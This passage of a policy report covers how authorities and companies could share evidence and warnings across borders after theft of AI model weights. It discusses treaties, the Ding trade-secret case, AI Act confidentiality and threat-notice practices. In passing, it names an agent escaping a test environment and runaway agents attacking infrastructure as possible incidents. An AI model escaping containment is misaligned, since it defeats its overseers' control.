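Police can sometimes ask a provider directly for basic customer records, because American law does not generally stop providers from voluntarily giving these to foreign authorities, unlike the contents of messages. Eurojust (2024), the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, calls voluntary disclosure a viable alternative but raises concerns about when a company may answer. The company can also decline, and the request may lead it to warn its customer.

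### The EU's new e-Evidence orders

Since 18 August 2026, authorities in 26 EU countries have been able to send binding orders to a provider's representative in another EU country. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, the provider must produce the data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A separate order requires the provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30. ComplexDiscovery's *The eight-hour clock starts today* adds that a company ignoring an order can face a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

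An American prosecutor cannot issue these orders but may benefit from them indirectly. If the Dutch police opened their own investigation and found that the thief used an email account with a provider represented in Ireland, a Dutch judicial authority could order the account's records from the provider's representative there. The Dutch could then share the records with the Americans through a joint team or in reply to a formal request. They would use ordinary Dutch law to obtain evidence from the server, because its host is in the Netherlands.

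The type of crime also affects what an authority may demand. It may demand a customer's name in almost any criminal case, but it may demand the contents of messages and most records of who communicated with whom only if the offence has a maximum sentence of at least three years or is on a list of specified offences. The list includes hacking but not the Dutch offence of merely copying data without right, which also has too short a maximum sentence. Dutch police investigating an insider's theft might therefore obtain a name but not the suspect's messages. German investigators would have less difficulty, because German law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to three years in prison.

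The orders could also reach AI developers. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains that the rules cover some online and cloud services that store or process data for users. A developer that stores its customers' conversations may be covered. If so, a French or German prosecutor could demand those conversations from the developer's EU representative, but American law might forbid the developer to comply. The regulation has a procedure for such conflicts, but a lasting solution would need an agreement between the EU and the United States. According to ComplexDiscovery, the rules for transatlantic conflicts were still unsettled in August 2026.

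It is too early to say how well the system works. Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) warned on the first day of significant gaps in its implementation in the Netherlands and many other EU countries. Agence Europe's *Implementing e-evidence package, Eurojust identifies issues related to notifications* reports that Eurojust had identified problems earlier in the year with notifications, deadlines and differences between national systems. Even if some companies miss the ten-day limit, it is a large improvement on ten months.

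### Two treaties that are not yet in force

The Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention would bring some of this speed to countries outside the EU. It would let authorities order a customer's details directly from a provider in another country. If the provider refused, or did not answer within 30 days or any longer period set in the order, the authorities could use a faster form of assistance between governments.

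Under that procedure, the requested state would have to make reasonable efforts to serve the order within 45 days. The provider would then have up to 20 days to produce customer details and up to 45 days to produce traffic data, meaning records of when and with whom a user communicated. In the example, the provider should produce the name of the person who rented the Dutch server within 65 days and the traffic data within 90, and sending them on would take additional time.

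Outside an emergency, obtaining the stolen weights would still take longer, because the 65-day and 90-day procedures do not cover the contents of a disk and the prosecutor would have to use the ordinary route. The Protocol also lets countries opt out of direct orders altogether and exclude traffic data from the faster procedure between governments.

The Protocol needs five ratifications and had four by mid-November 2026. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention on enhanced co-operation* lists Hungary and Costa Rica as the most recent, after Japan and Serbia. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands have signed but not ratified it. A fifth ratification would bring it into force, but it would not help anyone in the example until both the requesting and responding countries had joined.

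The UN Convention against Cybercrime is further from entering into force. In *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, Propp (2026) counted 96 signatories in early December but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs. The Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam in its entry *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*. The United States has not signed, and the Netherlands had not signed as of September 2026.

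The UN treaty matters for weight theft mainly because China and Russia have signed it. It could one day give countries such as Britain a shared treaty under which to request electronic evidence from them. It would cover cooperation on any "serious" crime, meaning one that carries a prison sentence of at least four years. *Countries are hiding censorship in 'cybercrime' bills*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, objects that many governments punish speech that severely and could use the treaty to pursue their critics. This objection concerns requests that democracies would receive, but it may also make them slower to ratify the treaty.

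Signing the UN Cybercrime Convention would not make China willing to cooperate. The United States and China have had a legal assistance agreement since 2001, so the lack of a treaty is not the main obstacle. Each side can still refuse requests on grounds of security or sovereignty, and a Chinese company would still need its government's approval to hand over data. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that China has proposed adding intellectual-property offences to the convention. That might make it easier to establish that both countries regard a theft as a crime, but it would not remove the other grounds for refusal.

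### Is weight theft an emergency?

The fastest procedures are for emergencies. Under the Second Protocol, contact points could obtain any stored data, including the contents of a disk, without a formal request for legal assistance. But the protocol defines an emergency narrowly, as a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety.

Theft of weights alone almost certainly does not qualify as an emergency. The immediate damage is to the developer's property, and a person is in danger only if someone uses the model to cause harm. The Council of Europe's explanatory report expressly excludes future risks that are not yet imminent, and notes that emergency requests take a lot of work and delay other important cases.

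A developer could object that this test comes too late for AI. If the developer's own evaluations showed that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, the best time to act would be before anyone had a plan to use copies of it, because the police could not recover every copy once they had spread. This is a strong argument for changing the definition, but it only weakly supports reading the current text differently, because the drafters considered future risks and left them out.

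The answer would change if there were evidence of an intended attack. The report's examples include threats to critical infrastructure that put someone's life or safety at imminent risk. Messages in which a buyer of the stolen model discussed shutting down a hospital's computers that week would probably be enough. The developer's test results could then help show that the threat was realistic.

In another of the report's examples, authorities may need data after a terrorist attack to find out whether more attacks are imminent, so they need not already know that one is coming. By analogy, if someone had used the stolen model in a deadly attack, prosecutors could ask for emergency access to the Dutch server's records to find out whether more were coming.

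The country that receives the request decides whether there is an emergency. An American prosecutor who was convinced of the danger would still have to persuade a Dutch official with facts rather than general warnings about powerful AI.

Other emergency rules set similar tests. Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026) ties the EU's eight-hour deadline to an imminent threat to a person. US law lets providers voluntarily disclose the contents of messages to US authorities when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. The EU's Code of Practice requires a report of a serious weight theft within five days even if nobody is in danger. A regulator could therefore know about the theft within a week, while prosecutors were still waiting for a response to a non-emergency request.

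The prosecutor can still send a preservation request or mark the formal request as urgent, neither of which requires a danger to life. Under the original Budapest Convention, authorities can exchange urgent requests by email. The Convention sets no deadline for providing the evidence itself, so it matters that the prosecutor gives a good reason for the urgency, such as the imminent end of the thief's rental contract, rather than a vague reference to national security.

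### What the Ding case required

No prosecutor is publicly known to have used these tools to recover stolen weights. The case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, shows what an American court requires when a theft of AI secrets has foreign links, although the files in that case concerned AI infrastructure, not model weights.

In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Both offences require proof that the defendant knowingly took a trade secret. Trade-secret theft also requires proof that he meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. Economic espionage requires proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected to it.

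Evidence held in the United States was enough to prove the theft. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding uploaded the files to a personal Google Cloud account and downloaded them to his own computer shortly before he left Google. Google was both the victim and the account's host, so it could document where the files came from and where they went. Prosecutors alleged that an intern had used Ding's badge to make it look as if he was in the office while he was in China. Google would also have held the badge records.

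The defence argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales de tecnología* (2026). The jury rejected this argument. A developer whose model weights were open to half its staff would face the same one. Access logs showing that only a few people could read the files would be good evidence against such a claim.

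The espionage charges against Ding failed on 20 August 2026. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Judge Vince Chhabria found insufficient evidence that Ding intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or knew that it would. Prosecutors did have evidence of a link with China. The US Department of Justice cited Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote about helping the country build world-class computing infrastructure.

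Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes the order in which the judge asked what Ding knew or intended between May 2022 and April 2023, when he was copying the files. The difficulty seems to have been that he applied to the programme later in 2023, and the application does not prove what he intended while copying them.

Messages stored in China might have filled the gap, but they might equally have shown that Ding had no such plan at the time, so the acquittal can't simply be blamed on a failure of international cooperation. The case suggests that prosecutors should identify early which part of a charge depends on foreign evidence. If they doubt they can get it, they can add a charge that they can prove without it, as the prosecutors did here.

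On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months. Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Many of the fast tools are available only for crimes with a high enough maximum sentence, but an overworked foreign office may give more weight to the likely sentence when choosing which request to answer first.

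The theft in the example would be harder to prove than Ding's. Ding put the files in an account run by the company he was stealing from, whereas the Californian thief used a Dutch server that he could wipe. The developer's records would cover only the American end of the theft. The prosecutor would need Dutch help to show who rented the server and what arrived there. Showing what the final recipient knew would require help from a country that refuses to give it.

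Governments can impose sanctions on weaker proof than a criminal conviction requires. *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google* (Hess, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* notes that he was still appealing his conviction at the time. Sanctions do not require a jury or the cooperation of the country where the companies are based. They can make it harder for a company to profit from stolen weights, but they do not help investigators learn how many copies exist or who holds them.

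## Sharing between regulators and between governments

Regulators can exchange information even when nobody has opened a criminal case. In the example, the AI Office should receive the developer's first report within five days of the discovery, but British officials may not learn of the theft until the stolen model appears on a website in their country. The AI Office can warn them in confidence only if EU law allows it and Britain has a suitable authority to receive the warning.

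### What Article 78 allows

Article 78 of the AI Act sets out how authorities must treat the information they collect, and Article 55 applies it to serious-incident reports. It has five paragraphs, which took effect in August 2025:

- Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep information confidential. They must protect trade secrets (including source code), investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified material.
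- Paragraph 2 tells authorities to request only data they strictly need, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and delete them once they have served their purpose.
- Paragraph 3 restricts the disclosure of certain information about AI systems that police, border and asylum authorities use, so it will rarely matter after a weight theft.
- Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings. It also preserves duties to provide information under national criminal law.
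- Paragraph 5 allows the Commission and member states to give confidential information to regulators outside the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, this secrecy is meant to ensure trustful cooperation between authorities. Because of the duty to delete, a foreign regulator that asks for a report two years later may find that the AI Office no longer has it, so the developer's own records are the safer source.

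Under paragraph 5, the exchange must be necessary and must comply with any relevant international and trade agreements. The recipient must be a "regulatory authority", and the EU side must already have an arrangement with it that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality. The Act doesn't define "adequate". It also doesn't oblige the Commission to share anything, or to ask the developer's permission before sharing.

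As of early December 2026, no arrangement of this kind is publicly known for AI incident reports. The Commission and Singapore signed an administrative arrangement on AI safety in November 2024 that includes exchanging information, but nothing public indicates that it covers confidential reports. The EU also has agreements with the United States and Britain on protecting classified information, but these help little because a company's incident report is normally confidential but not classified.

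Medicines regulators have shown that governments can arrange to share companies' trade secrets. In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) specific power to share them with foreign governments, and in 2017 the FDA and the EU completed an arrangement that lets the FDA share full inspection reports, including trade secrets. A federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, so an AI arrangement might need a similar law if information is to flow in both directions.

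Until an arrangement exists, the developer can send a copy of its report directly to the foreign authority, after the checks described earlier. The AI Office could suggest this when it receives the first report.

### Finding an American counterpart

The United States has no direct equivalent of the AI Office. Several bodies could receive a report, but each has a drawback.

| Body | Why it might be suitable | Drawback |
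|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department | Tests advanced models | Has no regulatory powers |
| CISA | Investigates intrusions and warns victims | Defends networks; does not supervise AI developers |
| Federal Trade Commission | Can already share confidential files with foreign agencies that investigate similar practices | Deals with unfair or deceptive business conduct and does not receive AI incident reports |
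| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives AI incident reports | Can act only for one state |
| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Will receive AI incident reports from January 2027 | Is new, and can act only for one state |

CAISI has the most relevant expertise. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes that the US AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks. But CAISI works with developers by agreement and cannot give them orders, so it may not count as a "regulatory authority" under Article 78(5). The same applies to Britain's AI Security Institute. On a strict reading, neither could receive a confidential report about a stolen model, even though they are the two foreign bodies best able to judge how dangerous the model is.

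The Commission could instead make an arrangement with the Commerce Department as a whole. The department regulates exports, which should satisfy the wording, and it could ask CAISI to assess the report. Developers might dislike this because in June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The arrangement would need to specify whether the export officials may also read the reports.

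### What American states may pass on

California's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign authorities, and courts often treat such lists as complete, so sending a report directly to the EU or the UK would be legally risky. California could instead send it to a federal agency, which would have to decide whether its own rules allowed it to pass the report abroad.

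New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is more open, allowing the state's AI office to send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The ordinary meaning of that phrase includes foreign regulators. However, the provision names only the state's attorney general and exempts forwarded reports from New York's public-records law, which suggests that legislators were thinking of American recipients. That exemption would not bind a foreign authority, which might have to release the report under its own freedom-of-information law.

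A single transfer from New York is therefore defensible, although nobody has tested it in court. A standing agreement would be harder to defend, because the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to a state's agreement with a foreign power. However, states make many informal, non-binding arrangements with foreign governments without asking Congress.

Officials in California and New York can also withhold a report. California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity and national security before sending one, while New York officials may consider similar risks.

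Arnold and Llerena also object to limits in some state laws on how agencies may share what they learn from companies' assessments of models in internal use. These assessments may be the best source of information relevant to national security. California's list of what officials may forward includes incident reports and whistleblowers' reports but not summaries of these assessments. New York's list also includes the summaries.

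California and New York will usually have nothing to share about weight theft, since they require a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Foreign regulators could learn a little from the states' anonymised annual summaries. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and New York's is due a year later. California would not have to include a report it received in February 2027 in a summary until January 2028.

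### The case for exchange and the objections

Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the actions it leads to. They accept that a system for sharing reports with allies would cost something to set up, but think that not building one would be a missed opportunity. Their argument is especially convincing for weight theft. The AI Office could fine a developer for failing to report a theft, but it could not inspect a suspect service in Britain, and a report kept in Brussels would not help the people who could inspect that service.

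Companies can object that each foreign reader is another risk to their trade secrets. A root-cause analysis may reveal how a developer stores its weights, and the recipient's country may have AI companies that would want that information. A confidentiality promise is also hard to enforce against a foreign government. But the British authority in the example needs only the model's name, the date of the theft and a way to recognise a service running the stolen copy, so the AI Office could send those facts and withhold the rest, including the root cause.

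Each copy of a report is also another target for hackers. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and traded on company announcements before they became public. A report describing an unrepaired flaw would be at least as attractive to thieves. The risk of theft is a good reason to withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the flaw, but it only weakly supports delaying the warning.

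Fear of enforcement is harder to address. The EU Code's assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing does not bind American or British authorities. After the June order, a developer might also worry that reporting a theft to the US government would lead to restrictions on its model. Companies that expect such consequences will put less in their reports, so the AI Office would learn less.

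CIRCIA, the American cyber-reporting law, generally bars federal and state governments from using a company's report to CISA as grounds for regulatory action against that company. A confidentiality arrangement could include the same protection, which would partly address companies' reluctance to report fully. Regulators would lose an easy way to punish careless developers, but fuller reports seem worth that loss, and regulators could still act on evidence they obtained by other means.

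### How securities regulators do it

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that the AI sector learn from how aviation and nuclear energy organise information sharing. Securities regulators are a closer parallel because they routinely exchange confidential records about suspected wrongdoers under a multilateral memorandum that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) created in 2002.

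Suppose a Dutch regulator suspects that someone used a Malaysian broker for insider trading. It sends a written request to a named contact at the Malaysian regulator, explaining the facts, what it wants and why, and which laws the suspect may have broken. It also includes any information that could help find the records, and asks for precautions if the suspect must not learn of the inquiry. In an urgent case, it can telephone first and confirm in writing.

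The Malaysian regulator then provides what it already holds and obtains the rest from banks and brokers. Markets Media's *IOSCO tightens cross border cooperation* lists beneficial ownership information (who really owns an account or company) and transaction records among the material signatories share. The regulator can also take or compel a statement. It can't refuse on the grounds that the conduct would be legal in Malaysia, so the memorandum avoids the dual-criminality problem that can delay legal assistance.

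The Dutch regulator may use the records for the purpose it stated and for closely related ones, including civil or administrative proceedings and help with a criminal prosecution. It needs the Malaysian regulator's consent for any other use. It must keep the request and the records confidential, except where a permitted use requires disclosure. If a court or other body makes a legally enforceable demand for the records, the Dutch regulator must notify the Malaysian regulator before complying and raise any available legal objections.

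The Malaysians may refuse if:

- helping would break their own law
- the request does not follow the memorandum
- helping would harm the public interest or an essential national interest
- Malaysia has already begun a criminal case against the same people over the same facts, or has already punished them for it, unless the Dutch seek a different kind of sanction.

Signatories to the IOSCO memorandum must explain any refusal of a request. The memorandum is not legally binding, but regulators rely on it heavily. According to IOSCO, it had eight signatories in its first year and 129 by 2022, and signatories made more than 5,500 requests in 2021.

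Applicants have to prove that their laws let them cooperate. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reported that, at an earlier stage, IOSCO had accepted 67 jurisdictions and another 43 had completed the checks but still had legal obstacles to remove. CMS's *IOSCO* (2013) reports that the organization also put pressure on members that stayed outside by resolving to gradually reduce their influence over its decisions, on the grounds that they could become safe havens for wrongdoers.

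The system has sometimes failed. China's securities regulator signed the memorandum in 2007, yet in 2012 the SEC began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of large accounting firms that had withheld audit papers. The firms said that Chinese law prevented them from handing the papers over. IOSCO approved an enhanced memorandum in 2017. The SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU* says it covers audit papers, telephone and internet records, compelled interviews and guidance on freezing assets. Far fewer regulators have signed it than the original, although the Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025) announced that the commission had joined in May 2025.

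### What AI regulators lack

AI regulators could copy the memorandum's text in a few weeks, but they lack several things that make it work, most importantly legal power. A securities regulator can order a broker to produce records, whereas CAISI and the British institute depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily. If the AI Office asked either of them for a developer's access logs, it might receive only what the developer chose to give.

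Signatories to the securities memorandum all police insider trading and market manipulation, so each understands a request about either. Regulators have no such shared basis for requests about weight theft, because the rules on reporting it differ so much. Brokers must also keep transaction records that let regulators reconstruct a trade, but no comparable rule requires every AI developer to log access to its weights.

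Countries' incentives to share also differ from those in securities regulation. Almost every country has a stock market and expects to need foreign help at some point, so it has a reason to help others. But most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and most other countries would request much more information than they could provide. The EU is an exception because its reporting rules give it information that the US government may not have.

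A small agreement between the EU, the United States, Britain and a few others would therefore be more realistic than a global one. It should include the same limits on use and the same duty to give notice of legal demands. Each member would also have to name one authority with the power to obtain records, which might require new legislation in Britain and the United States.

### AI security institutes and cyber agencies

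The AI security institutes already have regular contact, but mainly about testing. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of institutes in November 2024, and a year later the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In their public work, members have run joint tests of models and compared their methods. They have not published any commitment to exchange confidential incident reports.

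The British and American institutes have a closer relationship. In a memorandum signed in April 2024, the two governments planned to run joint tests, exchange staff and share information about models' capabilities and risks. "Risks" is broad enough to include lessons from an incident, such as a new way for an agent to escape from a test environment. But the memorandum does not give either institute a legal right to a developer's files or release it from its promises to the developer.

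After the theft in the example, the British institute could show CAISI its test for whether a suspect model derives from another, which it can share because the method is its own. If the institute had tested the stolen model before release, it would also know how dangerous the model was. It would probably need the developer's consent to share those results, because developers might stop giving it early access if it passed on their secrets. Developers could agree in advance that institutes may exchange results on a model if its weights are stolen.

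*Looking ahead* (2025), a paper on how the AI Office and the British institute could work together, similarly recommends consistent communication about incidents, closer coordination on evaluations and separate work where confidentiality requires it. That makes sense for general lessons from incidents, but a confidential report about a named company falls under both the recommendation to communicate and the recommendation to work separately.

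Cyber agencies have more practice exchanging information about real attacks. CISA and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, signed a working arrangement in 2023 that includes sharing threat information. They can normally exchange the addresses and tools an attacker used without naming the victim. In the example theft, the Dutch server's address could therefore reach European defenders long before anyone decided who may read the developer's report.

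Some agencies also limit what they share with enforcement bodies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has agreed with the country's data protection regulator not to pass on information a victim shared in confidence without first seeking the victim's consent. This makes it easier for a company to ask for help early.

These relationships have survived political disputes. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that more than 100 senior American and allied experts signed an open letter against the June export order within a week. But it found that trust between the European and American cyber communities remained strong because of years of joint operations and intelligence sharing. AI regulators have had little time to build similar trust.

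### The US–China incident channel

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House statement reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) both announced the channel and a wider dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, whose next round is due in November.

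The US and Chinese governments have not said publicly what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term would include a stolen model, and who the contacts on each side would be. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A model theft that had not yet caused harm would fit neither description.

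Triolo added that both countries would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Unless those requirements covered weight theft, the US government might have no evidence of it to share. He also thought how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

From September to late November, there was no public sign that the US-China channel for AI incident warnings was operating or that either government had used it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days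 later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Washington would be unlikely to send China evidence of a weight theft. If the suspects were in China, they could learn from a detailed warning what investigators knew. Even if the suspects were elsewhere, China, a rival, would learn that copies of a valuable American model were in circulation.

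The channel could be more useful later, if someone used the stolen model to attack a Chinese power grid. Chinese investigators might recognise the model and suspect the American government or the developer. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, raises a similar problem with runaway agents, where it is unclear how either government would assure the other that an attack was not deliberate. Washington could explain that thieves had taken the weights months earlier, and a time-stamped hash of the original theft report would show that the report predated the attack, though not that it was true.

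Sharing evidence with China would also depend on Chinese officials being willing to talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

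## Redacted notices and threat-information exchanges

A developer can send a redacted notice abroad without a treaty or confidentiality arrangement because the notice leaves out the material that such agreements protect. This is usually the fastest of the three routes, but the recipient sees less of the evidence and has to take more of the developer's account on trust.

### Writing the notice

The writer of a redacted notice should first decide who will read it. A Dutch cyber agency, a rival developer and a hospital can do different things about a stolen model, so they need different facts. An internet address lets a network engineer block traffic and search old logs for it. The name of the employee whose account the thief used helps the police but hardly anyone else.

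The writer then removes whatever would expose a victim, a source or the model's secrets. This takes more than deleting names, because other details can also be identifying. If only one informant attended a meeting, its date identifies him. A file size can identify a model, since few models have exactly the same size. Details that look harmless on their own may also identify the victim when combined, so a colleague who did not work on the case should try to guess the victim from the draft.

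Intelligence agencies often include a "tear line" in a secret report, with a version below it that recipients may detach and pass on. A developer can do something similar by writing the most public version first and adding details for closer partners. This is safer than cutting down a full report, where one missed sentence could reveal the victim. The writer should also create a new file for each version, because a black box drawn over text in a PDF often leaves the words underneath, where anyone can copy them.

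### The Traffic Light Protocol

A label at the top tells recipients how far they may pass the notice on. Most cyber agencies use the Traffic Light Protocol, which FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains. The current version, from 2022, has these labels:

- TLP:RED is for the individual recipients only.
- TLP:AMBER+STRICT allows recipients to share the notice inside their own organisation with people who need to know.
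- TLP:AMBER also allows them to share it with clients who need it to protect themselves.
- TLP:GREEN allows sharing within the recipient's wider community, but not in public.
- TLP:CLEAR sets no limit.

For a notice to a partner agency, AMBER+STRICT is usually more practical than RED, because an official who receives a RED notice is not allowed to show it to the colleague who could search the logs. Anyone who wants to share a notice more widely than its label allows must ask the sender.

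The labels are a convention with no legal force of their own. A sender can stop sharing with someone who ignores them, but generally cannot sue unless the recipient also signed a contract. They also do not override freedom-of-information laws, court orders or the export and privacy rules described earlier.

### One finding for three audiences

Suppose the developer's file on the theft records that an intruder logged in through a contractor's maintenance account at 02:14 on 3 March and opened the weight files. He sent them to one address in the Netherlands over the next 22 hours, using a copying program with the same name as a common backup tool.

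| Reader and label | What the notice contains | What it leaves out | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch cyber agency (AMBER+STRICT) | The victim's name, exact times, the server's address, hashes of the program and of the weight files | The contractor's name, the layout of the storage | Contact the host, look for other victims of the same server, alert the police |
| Closed group of AI developers (AMBER) | The server's address, the program's hash, the week of the theft, the use of a maintenance account | The names of the victim and the model, exact times, the file size | Search their logs for the same address and program, block both, check their contractors' accounts |
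| The public (CLEAR) | An intruder used a contractor's account to copy an AI model over about a day | Anything that identifies the victim, the server or the program | Restrict contractors' access, set alarms for long transfers to unfamiliar addresses |

The Dutch agency should get its notice first, and the notices to other developers should wait until the host confirms that it has preserved the server's data. If other developers blocked the Dutch address before then, the thief might notice and wipe the server. The wait should be short, because the same intruder may be inside another developer's network.

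Leaving out the victim's name gives little protection in a small group. In a group of six companies, each company can rule itself out, which leaves five candidates. If the notice also gave the file size, readers could probably identify the victim. The group's staff could send the notice for the victim, but this would not add any candidates.

Notices could also go to cloud hosts and model-sharing platforms, which could use hashes of the weight files to recognise an exact copy as soon as someone uploaded it. Publishing the hashes would reach more platforms but could also lead the thief to change the files. The developer would do better to give the hashes to the largest hosts under AMBER+STRICT.

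The public notice in the table helps other companies defend themselves, but it would not help a customer of the British interface because the customer could not tell from it which model was stolen. If the developer believes the stolen model could help someone cause serious harm, it should name the model, even though doing so would be embarrassing. No version of the notice replaces a mandatory report.

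### How experts rank information sharing

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked experts what the field should work on first. Trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons ranked second for importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, but only sixth for cost-effectiveness. Frameworks and playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third for cost-effectiveness.

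The researchers interviewed senior specialists, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored the most promising ideas for importance. Seven other experts judged how hard each idea would be to carry out. The cost-effectiveness score combines importance, the effort required and how much others are already doing. Information sharing therefore probably ranked lower because the experts thought it hard to organise, or because others had already started on it.

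The paper's subtitle, "A Field-Wide Agenda", overstates the reach of a vote by 14 people. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests security for AI laboratories and governments, and its researchers helped to design the method. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several recommendations, such as those on security testing and audits. Information sharing is not among the examples it gives, so the conflict of interest matters less here. A larger limitation is that the experts ranked sharing between laboratories, industry and government in general, so their ranking does not show how much they would value sharing with other countries.

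### Where companies can exchange warnings

The Frontier Model Forum, a private body, runs the exchange with the clearest rules. In March 2025, its members signed an agreement to tell one another about risks from the most capable models. The Forum has piloted the exchange among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Members may share information about flaws in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A warning about stolen weights would fall under threats.

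Recipients may use the information only for listed safety or security purposes, such as improving their detection systems or preparing for similar incidents. The list does not mention police investigations or lawsuits. A member that wanted the Dutch police to see another member's notice should therefore ask that member to send it. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete security improvements at its members, but gives no figures.

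| | Frontier Model Forum agreement | CISA's AI playbook | Proposed AI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Six companies | Any AI developer, provider or user that chooses to take part | AI developers and US agencies, perhaps also operators of critical infrastructure |
| Legal basis | A voluntary agreement between the companies | Voluntary; relies on existing law | The Department of Homeland Security would set it up |
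| Content | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Signs of attacks, weaknesses and details of incidents | Threat intelligence in both directions |
| Foreign access | None for governments so far | Through CISA, which works with partner agencies abroad | Depends on its membership rules |

All six companies are American or belong to American groups. A French developer targeted next by the same thief would not hear about the theft through the Forum. The Forum plans to admit more companies and is exploring how to share information with governments, though it does not specify which ones.

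CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses to the agency, and includes checklists of useful details. Unlike the Forum's agreement, it gives a company an indirect way to reach foreign governments. The company could send CISA the Dutch address under an AMBER label and ask the agency to pass it to its Dutch counterpart.

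An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) collects warnings for one industry and distributes them to its members. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security, to serve critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) recommends one that would link the leading AI developers with national security agencies. The paper is mainly concerned with attackers who secretly alter a model, but the same centre could handle theft. Developers could report an intrusion, and the agencies could tell them whether the same group had attacked others.

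An American information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can have foreign members. The financial industry's ISAC has members in more than 75 countries. This would be harder for an AI ISAC that passed on classified intelligence, so it might need a restricted group for American companies and a wider one for everyone else.

The draft SAFE scheme from the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source software projects, takes a more public approach and includes a 30-day publication rule. A short, fixed period makes sense for a software flaw that users can repair, but publishing that soon after a weight theft could alert the suspect while a prosecutor was still waiting for the Dutch disk. Such a rule would need an exception for criminal investigations.

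### The American liability shield

Companies worry that a warning could lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows companies to share signs of an attack and protects them from lawsuits over sharing that follows its rules. Before sending anything, they must remove personal information that they know has no direct connection with the threat. Giving the information to the federal government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege.

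The Act's definition of a threat indicator covers addresses and hashes, but also a description of the information an attacker took, so a developer could report that a model's weights were stolen.

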